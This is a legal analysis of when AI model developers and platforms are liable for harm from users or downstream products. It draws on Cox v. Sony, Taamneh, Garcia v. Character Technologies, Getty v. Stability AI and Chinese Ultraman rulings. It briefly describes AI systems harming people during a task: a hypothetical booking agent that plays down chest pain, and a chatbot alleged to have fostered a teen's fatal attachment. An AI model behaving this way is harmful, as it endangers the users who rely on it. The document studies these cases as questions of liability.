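Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal sharing of songs and traces it to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years. Cox could use a notice to identify the account, but not the household member or coffee shop customer who had shared the songs.

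Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice. After further notices it suspended access, at first until the subscriber responded and later until the subscriber phoned. After 13 notices it could close the account. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) record both sides' accounts of this system. Cox claimed that it had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified. Sony replied that Cox had closed only 32 accounts for infringement but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills, and it cited employees who had put subscription revenue ahead of acting on the notices.

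Sony sued over 10,017 works, which exposed Cox to as much as $1.5 billion, and the jury awarded $1 billion. It found Cox liable for both contributory infringement and vicarious infringement, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected the vicarious theory because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, and it ordered a new decision on damages. But it upheld the finding of contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe was culpable enough.

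The appeals courts had disagreed about how much a supplier must know. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a commentary that a Columbia University journal published three weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, sets out the split:

- The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held a provider liable if it knew or had reason to know of infringement and failed to take "simple measures" against it.
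- The Fourth Circuit required knowledge specific enough for the provider to act on, and near certainty that infringement would follow from continued service.
- The Second and Tenth Circuits, according to the commentary, required actual knowledge and some act of assistance.

The description of the Second Circuit is doubtful. Judge Sidney Stein, who sits in New York and is bound by that court's rulings, let a claim against OpenAI proceed under a standard of "actual or constructive knowledge", according to *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

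All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as the software distributors in *Grokster* did, or that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Serving known infringers proves neither. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged piracy, though its efforts were weak. The Court ruled out liability based only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it".

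Law professor Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the *Cox* majority seemingly rejected a test appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting the routes to liability to two. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other theories from the judge-made common law, such as aiding and abetting. She warned that under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a man who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy.

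### Aiding and abetting after Twitter v. Taamneh

The Court had already considered aiding and abetting in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms recommended its material to receptive users, and that the companies removed too little of it.

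The justices unanimously rejected the claim. To be liable, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in a wrong in a way that helps it succeed. The justices accepted that, on the family's account, the companies knew they were playing some part in the group's activities, but the family had not alleged that the companies knowingly gave substantial help with the attack itself. The Court considered knowledge and assistance together, so that weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other, and it found both weak. The companies had given the Islamic State no special treatment, their algorithms handled its videos like any others, and the family mostly complained that the companies had failed to act.

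One allegation, against Google alone, closely resembles the facts of *AGCOM*. Google had reportedly reviewed and approved Islamic State videos before sharing advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The CJEU later held that such a review gave Google specific knowledge of what a set of videos contained. The US Supreme Court found the allegation insufficient because the family had not described the approved videos, the number of accounts or the sums paid. The CJEU was also deciding a less serious question, whether Google could keep an immunity rather than whether it had participated in a killing.

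The justices applied the same principles in 2025 in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, where Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. As Justice Sotomayor recounts in her *Cox* opinion, the Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling guns unlawfully. Mexico still lost, because it had not identified particular illegal sales and because the manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, who then sold to the dealers. A developer that publishes open weights is in a similar position, since it can be sure that somebody will misuse the model but has no authority over the people who alter and redistribute it.

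Sotomayor thought knowledge can sometimes prove intent. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court may treat the supplier as intending the shooting even if he did not want it. In her view, Cox's knowledge did not prove intent because the notices identified internet connections, not the people using them. This was clearest for the regional internet providers that each resold Cox's service to thousands of users.

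### A developer that receives notices about a customer

Suppose a model developer sells access to a model it hosts, and a publisher writes to it fifty times with proof that one customer's app gives readers whole chapters of the publisher's novels. The developer does nothing. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, that alone does not make the developer contributorily liable, because the model has many lawful uses and ignoring letters is not encouragement. The answer would change if the developer had advertised its model as a way to read novels without paying, or had built the customer a tool useful only for copying the novels.

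The developer probably knows more than Cox did, because it may have logs of every prompt and answer, linked to an account. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, those logs would put it in a much weaker position than Cox, at least if one person uses the account. If the customer is a business with thousands of users of its own, the developer's position would be closer to Cox's with the regional providers. But only two justices took that approach, and under the majority's rule even perfect knowledge is not enough for liability.

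The developer also has more control than an internet provider, because it can filter a model's answers. The majority noted that internet providers cannot directly control how people use their connections. In copyright law, this control matters mainly for vicarious liability, which *Cox* left unchanged because the justices had declined to review that part of the case. The publisher would still have to show that the developer profited directly from the copying. The Fourth Circuit did not think that Cox's subscription fees met this requirement. A developer that charges for each word of output arguably profits from every copied chapter, though it charges the same for lawful text.

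Finally, the publisher could argue that the developer itself made the copies, which is how the Munich court treated OpenAI. That would be a claim of direct infringement, and the rule in *Cox* concerns only liability for infringement by others.

Suppose the letters come from a hospital and warn the developer that a booking agent running on its hosted model keeps offering routine appointments to people with chest pain. *Cox* has little bearing on an injured patient's claim. The Court started from the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and it matched its two routes to liability with patent law. A patient would argue that the developer was itself careless, and she would not have to prove that it intended to harm her. The letters would be strong evidence that the developer could foresee the danger.

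Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable because it can adapt to a technology with so many uses. He would also extend it so that, if a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, the injured person could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. That would help plaintiffs who cannot see how the developer trained and tested the model.

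*Taamneh* reaches further than *Cox* because the Court drew on general common-law principles to interpret the terrorism statute. It matters most when a customer deliberately does wrong. If a fraudster uses the hosted model to write messages to his victims, and one of them sues the developer for aiding him, she will not win just by showing that the developer knew some customers were fraudsters. Even a letter naming this fraudster might not be enough if the developer only kept providing the same service it gave everyone else. The victim might do better with a negligence claim, but she would first have to persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty to stop him.

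### How courts have applied Cox to AI companies

Before *Cox*, copyright owners could get claims against AI companies past the first stage by alleging knowledge. In addition to Judge Stein's ruling on OpenAI, a court allowed music publishers to proceed against Anthropic on the allegation that it knowingly let its model Claude output their lyrics and benefited financially (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025).

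AI companies began citing *Cox* within weeks of the decision (Robertson, *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*, 2026). OpenAI asked Judge Stein to reject the *New York Times*' contributory claim, arguing that the newspaper could not prove intent, and the newspaper dropped the claim in June (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). By early August, Stein had permanently dismissed the claims by the *Times* and other news publishers that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

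Those orders have limited value as precedent. The publishers gave up the old theory voluntarily, so Stein did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. He rejected the new theories because the newspapers had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. Another publisher, Ziff Davis, can still revive its claims about several later models, including o3 and GPT-5. Even so, well-funded plaintiffs evidently thought that a claim based on knowledge and contribution could no longer succeed.

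In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided on 5 May 2026, three authors relied on tailoring instead. They alleged that NVIDIA's software toolkit for building language models came with scripts (small automated programs) for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the authors had targeted only the scripts, and the judge accepted that these plausibly had no lawful use (Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, 2026). He dismissed the vicarious claim because the authors had not alleged that NVIDIA could control its customers' infringement or profited directly from it, but he allowed them to try again (Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, 2026).

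This ruling suggests that the outcome can depend on how narrowly a court defines the service. A base model has many lawful uses, while a LoRA trained only to imitate one living illustrator's drawings may have few, although imitating a style is not necessarily infringement. The narrower the component, the more easily a plaintiff can argue that its maker tailored it to infringement, so fine-tuners have more reason than developers to worry about this part of *Cox*.

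*Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, is harder to reconcile with it. A photographer sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 takedown notices and alleged that the company did nothing. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. All three of the photographer's copyright theories survived. The firm concludes that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringements.

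That conclusion is probably too confident. The Supreme Court mentioned Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not induced anyone to infringe, but did not make them a condition of winning. It also repeated an earlier statement that failing to take steps against infringement is not enough for contributory liability. If higher courts follow *Grecco*, a developer that ignores the publisher's fifty letters would be worse off than one that sends its customer a few mild warnings.

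Film studios have sued AI developers over images and videos that users generate with the developers' models. On 22 May 2026, a federal judge in California allowed Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to pursue direct and secondary claims against the makers of Hailuo AI, a program that generates near-perfect likenesses of their characters (Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances*, 2026). One defendant, the Singapore company Nanonoble, had relied on *Cox*. In July the image-generation company Midjourney asked for judgment on similar grounds, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios answered that *Cox* still permits claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid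 To Trim Copyright Case*).

### The allegations against Google in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app for talking with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it and came to believe that one of the characters was real. He died by suicide in February 2024. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

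The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the order does not establish that Google did anything Garcia alleged. Google's spokesperson told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

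According to Garcia, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might attach too much meaning to such a model's words. The founders began working on their own company before they left Google that November, and launched the app about a year later. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply cloud computing and specialised chips in return for a note that it could convert into shares.

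In August 2024, Character Technologies announced that Google would pay $2.7 billion to license its model, and Google rehired both founders. Sewell had died more than five months earlier, so the deal cannot have contributed to his death. Garcia used the deal to support a broader allegation that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, before returning with the technology.

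**Google as component maker.** Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm from a finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. This is strict liability, so Garcia did not need to prove that Google knew of a defect.

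The judge distinguished ideas from component parts. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to take its words too seriously.

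The reasoning about integration is less convincing. The judge inferred that Google had substantially participated in building its models into the app, largely because Google supplied computing power that the app could not have existed without. The app could not have existed without electricity either, so necessity alone cannot be the test. The judge contrasted an earlier Florida case, in which the court found no substantial participation by a company that had designed car seats together with the car manufacturer. Renting chips to a software company seems, if anything, further from product design than designing those seats was. On a full record, Garcia would probably have needed evidence that Google's engineers helped fit the model to the app.

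She also had to show that the app was a product, because strict liability does not cover services or ideas. The judge held that it was a product insofar as her claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, rather than from the ideas the characters expressed. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

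Garcia's second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. For this, she needed to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Constructive knowledge would not be enough, nor would evidence that Google had carelessly overlooked warning signs.

The judge found Google's internal research sufficient at this stage. If Google's employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, and Character Technologies had built its app on that model, then Google plausibly knew the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, points out the weakness in this inference. The judge could not consider evidence from Google about what it had corrected after 2021 or how Character Technologies had since changed the model. If Google believed the problem had been fixed, it did not have actual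 knowledge of a defect.

To decide whether Google's assistance was substantial, the judge contrasted it with Twitter's conduct in *Taamneh*. Twitter had offered the Islamic State the same service as everybody else, whereas Google had allegedly provided services that only highly sophisticated customers could buy and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. The amount and duration of Google's help, and the companies' close relationship, also counted in Garcia's favour.

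This tailoring differs from the kind in *Cox*. A supplier can adapt computing services closely to one customer without adapting them to anything unlawful, as cloud companies do for hospitals and banks. Under the Florida order, adapting a service to the customer can help prove assistance, but the plaintiff must still show that the supplier knew of the wrong.

Garcia's negligence claim also survived. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others and is in a position to control it, so both knowledge and control matter. The judge found that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public and could control it. But the judge treated the defendants as a group on this point, although Garcia alleged that Character Technologies launched the app. The judge didn't explain how Google could have changed a product that another company ran.

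No court tested these allegations against evidence. In January 2026, news organisations reported that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. The order is one trial judge's decision, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow. Families have since brought similar suits against OpenAI, including *Raine* and *Shamblin*, both of which Ramakrishnan cites. Because OpenAI develops and runs ChatGPT itself, courts can decide those cases without determining how far liability extends to an upstream supplier.

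### Knowledge alone and knowledge with participation

The four questions bring out how differently placed the two suppliers were. The column on Google describes allegations only.

| | Cox | Google in *Garcia* |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm, and how? | Cox could disconnect an account, but could not directly control what people did online. | Google could have withheld its technology and chips. Character Technologies could have redesigned the app. |
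| Who knew of the danger? | Cox knew which accounts people had used to infringe, but not who the infringers were. | Google knew from internal research that the underlying model was dangerous. |
| When did that matter? | While Cox continued to serve those accounts after receiving notices. | While Google assisted Character Technologies, which included supplying chips from May 2023. |
| What turned on the answer? | Contributory liability, which failed because Cox lacked intent. | Whether Garcia could go on to gather evidence and seek a trial. |

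Cox knew that people were misusing a connection that worked as it should, whereas Google allegedly knew that the technology it had helped to build was itself unsafe. A supplier in Google's alleged position doesn't need to know who will suffer harm, because a defect in the model can affect anyone who uses it. This makes actual knowledge easier to prove for a faulty model than for a neutral service, since a developer could learn of a fault in every copy from one well-documented report.

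The two decisions do not conflict, since one interprets copyright law and the other applies Florida tort law. A court could follow both by holding that a supplier is not liable merely for providing ordinary service to a known wrongdoer, but may be liable for helping to design a product it knows is defective. Many AI suppliers fall between those cases. A developer that offers the same hosted model to everyone and receives an occasional complaint looks more like Cox. One that sends engineers to fine-tune a model for a customer, after its own tests revealed a danger to that customer's users, looks more like Google as Garcia described it.

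In the clinic's case, the developer had published its weights and played no part in building the booking agent. A claim that it knowingly assisted the software firm would be weak even if it had read the researcher's warning about chest pain, because it gave the firm only what it gave everyone. The patient might still succeed under the component theory. Published weights are a working part of the finished agent, not merely an idea that others can imitate, so she could argue that the part was defective when the developer released it. She would not have to prove knowledge or any role in the integration, but she would have to persuade a court that a free download counts as a product and that the fault lay in the base model rather than the firm's fine-tuning.

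Using internal research as evidence may also deter companies from doing it. Google's employees studied the risks of LaMDA, and Google declined to release it, which was arguably the cautious choice. Garcia then cited their work to show that Google knew the app was dangerous. A company that had never studied the risks would have been harder to sue for aiding and abetting. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he doubts that any change to the liability rules can fully solve this. He therefore wants regulation that empowers public bodies or independent experts to make sure developers do the research properly. Negligence law reduces the problem somewhat because it can penalise a failure to test, but a plaintiff may struggle to prove what a test would have revealed if nobody ran it.

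## Open image models and their variants: Getty Images v. Stability AI and the Hangzhou Ultraman case

A developer that has published its model's weights cannot take them back, whereas Cox could disconnect a subscriber and Google could have stopped supplying chips to Character Technologies. Image models show the consequences well because people have downloaded, altered and shared them in large numbers since August 2022, when researchers released Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Some users run the model unchanged. Others fine-tune it by training a LoRA, a file that makes it reliably draw one character or person, and upload that file to a website where strangers can use it. Courts in London, Hangzhou and Guangzhou have ruled on different stages of this process.

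### Who released Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the English company Stability AI in January 2023 for using its pictures to train the model. Getty dropped that claim at the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped a copyright claim over pictures that users had generated, since Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of England and Wales decided the two main remaining claims on 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. The first was that the model sometimes reproduced Getty's trade marks in its pictures. The second was that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported into the United Kingdom.

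The judge first had to decide who had released versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. Researchers at CompVis, a group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, had posted the code on their GitHub page and the weights on their page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Stability had provided the computing power for training. It announced the release on its own site and linked to the researchers' pages. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had written to a potential backer about "our stable diffusion image model".

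The judge held that Stability was not directly liable for those downloads. She took Mostaque's "our" as a collaborator's wording, and she thought the links only told people where to find the files. The licence named two researchers "and contributors" as the copyright owners. Funding the model's development did not make Stability directly liable, and neither would commissioning someone else to publish it, because direct infringement of a statutory right requires more. Getty had expressly given up the argument that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers.

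Stability could presumably have prevented or delayed the release by withholding its computers, but the judge assigned direct responsibility according to who had published the files. A company that pays for a model and lets a university post it may therefore leave the university as the only party directly responsible for the downloads. A claimant might still win against the company by arguing joint liability, which Getty did not do.

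Stability was responsible for the early versions where it offered them itself, through its DreamStudio website and through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a hosted model. It also accepted responsibility for version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch and posted on its own pages in November 2022, and for later versions.

Two weeks before the first public release, a man who was apparently a Hugging Face engineer suggested giving the open model a different name from Stability's filtered service. He warned that otherwise people who made "horrible things" with an unfiltered copy would say that Stable Diffusion had made them, and that the distinction "may be hard to disentangle". The collaborators kept the same name for the model and the service.

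### Control over an unwanted watermark

Getty puts a grey watermark with its name on the pictures on its website and gives paying customers copies without it. The expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion sometimes produced a similar watermark because its training data had contained so many of them. One user who asked version 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden in blossom complained that half the results had something like Getty's watermark on them.

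Stability argued that its users made the pictures. Under the European case law that the judge applied, a company uses a trade mark only through active behaviour and direct or indirect control of the act. *Google France* established that Google did not itself use the brand names that advertisers chose as keywords, and Stability wanted the same treatment. It also relied on its licence, which stated, "You are accountable for the Output you generate".

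The judge rejected Stability's argument that the user was completely in control, which its barrister had accepted was an overstatement. She concluded that only Stability had any meaningful control over when a watermark appeared. Professor Farid, an expert witness, contrasted Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, in which a user places every pixel. He said that a Stable Diffusion user chooses the prompt but has no say over the training data or the filters, and "at some point I push a button and I lose control". Both sides agreed that nobody wants a watermark across a picture, so the judge found it hard to see how users could control when one appeared.

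She applied this to downloaded copies as well as to the hosted service. She accepted that Stability had less control over the downloads, because users could change the code or train the model further. But Stability had chosen the training images and filters for version 2.0 onwards, and had written the code that people ran at home. A choice made before release therefore counted as control over a picture that somebody later generated on their own computer, even if Stability did not know about the picture and could not stop it. As in *Coyote System*, the deciding factor was how engineers had set up the system in advance.

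This reasoning has a limit. Getty's own lawyers had said in an earlier hearing that criminal responsibility for generated images of child sexual abuse lies with the users who prompt for them. The judge accepted this and distinguished watermarks, which can appear when the user has not sought them. A developer is therefore more exposed to liability for output its users did not seek than for their deliberate abuse of the model. This distinction seems easier to apply than the Munich court's distinction between a simple prompt and a provocation, at least where no user would want the harm.

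The clinic's booking agent played down chest pain without being asked to, which was an accident of this kind. By the judge's reasoning, the developer would have controlled the result if the fault came from its training data, and the software firm would have if it came from the booking conversations. This is only an analogy, because the judge was applying trade mark law and did not consider a model that somebody else had fine-tuned.

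Getty's victory was also narrow, and the judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She found infringement based only on a few example pictures, involving Getty's iStock brand on hosted early versions and its main brand on version 2. She could not tell how many similar pictures users had made. She dismissed the claim over two later models, SD XL and version 1.6, because Getty had no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had generated a watermark with them.

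### Whether the weights are an infringing copy

British copyright law also makes people liable if they import or distribute an infringing copy in the course of business and know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were infringing copies because making them had involved copying its photographs.

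The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object, so a file of weights can be one. But she held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only for the short time that it held the copied work. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored any of the photographs, so Stability won on this claim.

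A week later, the Munich court held that lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because memorisation was central to GEMA's case, whereas Getty did not allege that the model stored its photographs. The London judge therefore did not have to resolve a dispute about memorisation. Still, the experts in London traced the watermarks to memorisation and agreed that some of a network's weights can be dedicated to individual patterns. A claimant who could prove that a model had memorised a whole photograph would have a better case than Getty did.

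In case an appeal court disagreed with her, the judge also decided what would follow if the weights did count as an infringing copy. Stability had distributed version 2 and the SD XL models through Hugging Face. People in the United Kingdom had downloaded them many times, perhaps millions of times, and each download was an importation. DreamStudio users had never received a copy, because the service ran on servers abroad, so the claim over DreamStudio would fail either way. Because this part of copyright law bases liability on who supplied the article, open release would then be riskier than hosting, even though a host keeps far more control over what people do with the model.

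The judge also listed evidence of what Stability knew. In June 2022, people in a company chat discussed the need to get "watermarks out of the dataset". In February 2023, an employee wrote that every model then in development was "not releasable", partly because the models reproduced logos and copyrighted artworks. Unlike the researcher's letter in the clinic example, the June 2022 chat took place before the model's first release, when the people involved could still have acted on what they knew.

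In December 2025 the judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025) gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She explained that no court had considered the point for an AI model before and that reasonable lawyers could differ on it. She refused Stability permission to appeal against her trade mark findings. The Court of Appeal heard the copyright appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

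### What open release takes from a developer and what it leaves

By the time of that December ruling, every version in dispute had been retired. Retiring a model ends its use on a hosted service but does not affect the copies on other people's computers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Stability had counted more than 200,000 downloads of Stable Diffusion by October 2022.

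A developer loses other powers besides recall. On its hosted service, Stability checked finished pictures for harmful content before sending them to the customer. It also scanned prompts for celebrities' names and changed them where necessary to avoid producing realistic pictures of well-known people. These filters were part of the service, not the weights, so they did not apply when somebody ran the model at home. Stability also could not see what that person was making.

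A developer also cannot cut such a person off. The licence for version 2 forbade using the model to harm children, defame people or break the law, but a developer can rarely act on a breach it cannot see. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. The CompVis researchers advised on their page against building products on the weights without adding safety mechanisms, but they could not make anyone follow that advice.

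The developer controls every decision made before publication, including the choice of training data. From version 1.2 of Stable Diffusion, training excluded images that a filter rated as more than 50 per cent likely to contain a watermark, and version 2.0 used another filter to exclude sexual material. Neither filter could be perfect, and watermarks kept appearing. Training data can also contain much more harmful material than watermarked images. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, mentions an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset.

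The developer also decides what to test, what the licence and documentation tell users, and when to publish. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public twelve days later. Such a gap gives a developer a chance, though a brief one in this case, to learn of faults before it releases the weights to the public.

Nobel and colleagues argue that a developer can open each part of an AI system to a different degree, rather than making a single yes-or-no choice about the whole. They divide the system into eight components, including weights, training data, system prompts and operating records. Many developers publish their weights but keep their training data secret, which leaves fine-tuners with the least help in finding inherited faults. Nobel and colleagues also describe a problem with California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.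 The bill would have required safety certifications covering monitoring and other duties after release, but no developer can perform those duties once its weights are public.

A law could exempt open developers from duties they cannot perform, or expect more of them before they publish. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, opposes any exemption based on openness itself. He argues that people assume the label "open source" brings immunity from liability, so critics have focused on which models deserve the label. He traces the idea of an open-source exemption back to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. Modern tort law does not let charities injure people with impunity, and he sees no reason to treat donors of code or AI differently. In his view, the generosity and usefulness of a gift do not outweigh the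 ordinary reasons for requiring due care.

The first argument for open release is that open models are useful. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's open Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading proprietary models at diagnosing complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model, and they reduce dependence on a few large companies.

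In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, defends open weights without asking for immunity. He argues that the Drupal project is not responsible merely because a fraudster builds a site with its code, but is responsible for how it handles reports of security holes. He would likewise hold model developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and product builders for the permissions they give an agent. He thinks a government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and the ban would meaningfully reduce the danger.

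Choi and the Drupal founder disagree less than their titles suggest, because developers can publish by default and still owe a duty of care at release. The harder disagreement is over who can afford that duty. Negligence law can take account of the cost of precautions, so a court need not expect a university group to test as thoroughly as a large company. But the group would still have to pay for its legal defence, without any revenue from the model. EU legislators have partly accepted this concern by excluding non-commercial open-source software from their new product liability rules. Such an exclusion protects people like the CompVis researchers, whom Getty did not sue, but it may leave someone injured by their model with nobody to claim compensation from.

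Choi's comparison seems right about developers that could have found a fault by ordinary testing. A developer that knows it will lose the ability to repair its model has a stronger reason to test it first, much as a company launching a satellite checks it more carefully than one selling a lorry. The comparison is less helpful where a third party later makes the model dangerous by training it on new data.

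### Ultraman LoRAs in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court's September 2024 case concerned a platform that hosted open-source image models. Users could upload pictures, train a LoRA on them and publish it for others to use in generating their own pictures. Some users had trained LoRAs on Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese television series, and the Shanghai company that held the rights in China sued the company that ran the platform.

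The court held that the platform had not directly infringed the copyright. Users had selected and uploaded the pictures of Ultraman, trained the LoRAs and decided to publish them. The platform had supplied the tools, and there was no evidence that it had agreed with users to jointly provide infringing works.

It was liable for helping them, however. Under China's Civil Code, an online service that knows or should know that a user is infringing, and fails to take the necessary measures, is jointly and severally liable with that user. The court found that the platform should have known, and several facts led it to that conclusion:

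- Ultraman is famous in China, and pictures of him appeared on the platform's home page and in a category for works based on well-known characters. Anybody running the site could have seen them.
- The platform earned money from the pictures that people generated, through paid memberships and credits, so it had a more direct interest in what they made than a company that only rents out storage.
- A LoRA trained on one character reproduces that character reliably. Once somebody had published an Ultraman LoRA, further infringing pictures were predictable.
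- The platform was able to review what it displayed and to block it. It did so after the dispute began, which suggested that it could have acted earlier.

The court ordered the platform to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan (a little over $4,000), including the claimant's costs. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision that December.

The Hangzhou court applied a stronger form of constructive knowledge than the CJEU allowed in *YouTube and Cyando*. It inferred knowledge from the character's fame and from how the site was organised and made money, without needing a notice about any particular file. Even so, the court did not require the platform to inspect everything. The pictures were on the platform's own home page, and a European court might well also have found that a diligent operator would have recognised them.

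The platform also had more control than a website that only stores LoRAs for download. Because it ran the generator, it could have stopped everyone from using an Ultraman LoRA by removing the file from its servers. If a download site had deleted the same file, it would have prevented new downloads, but people who already had copies could have kept using them.

### The Guangzhou website that called another company's model

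Seven months earlier, on 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court had decided a case that the same rights holder brought against a different kind of business. The defendant's website sent customers' prompts through an API to a model that another company ran. A customer who asked for Ultraman received a picture of him, although nobody had uploaded any pictures or trained a LoRA.

The Guangzhou court held the company running the website directly liable for copying and adapting the Ultraman character. It ordered the company to prevent further pictures of Ultraman, for instance by filtering keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan. It found the company careless because the site had no channel for complaints, gave users no warning about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained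 the model.

That refusal applies the control test sensibly, since the court ordered only what the company had the power to do. The finding of direct liability is harder to reconcile with the Hangzhou case. The Guangzhou company was held to be the infringer although it could do little beyond filtering what passed through its site, while the Hangzhou company, which hosted the models, the LoRAs and the generator, was held only to have helped users infringe. The outcomes probably differed because of who supplied Ultraman's appearance. Hangzhou users uploaded pictures of him, whereas the Guangzhou customer gave only a name and the service returned the likeness, which resembles the way ChatGPT answered GEMA's plain questions about songs.

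| | Stability AI, for downloads of version 2 | Hangzhou platform | Guangzhou website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm, and how? | Stability, by filtering its training images better. | Users, by not training the LoRAs. The platform, by reviewing and removing them. | The website, by filtering prompts. The other company, by changing its model. |
| Who knew, or should have known? | Stability knew of watermarks in its data, but the trade mark claim did not depend on this. | The platform should have known from its own pages. | The website should have foreseen infringement and taken precautions. |
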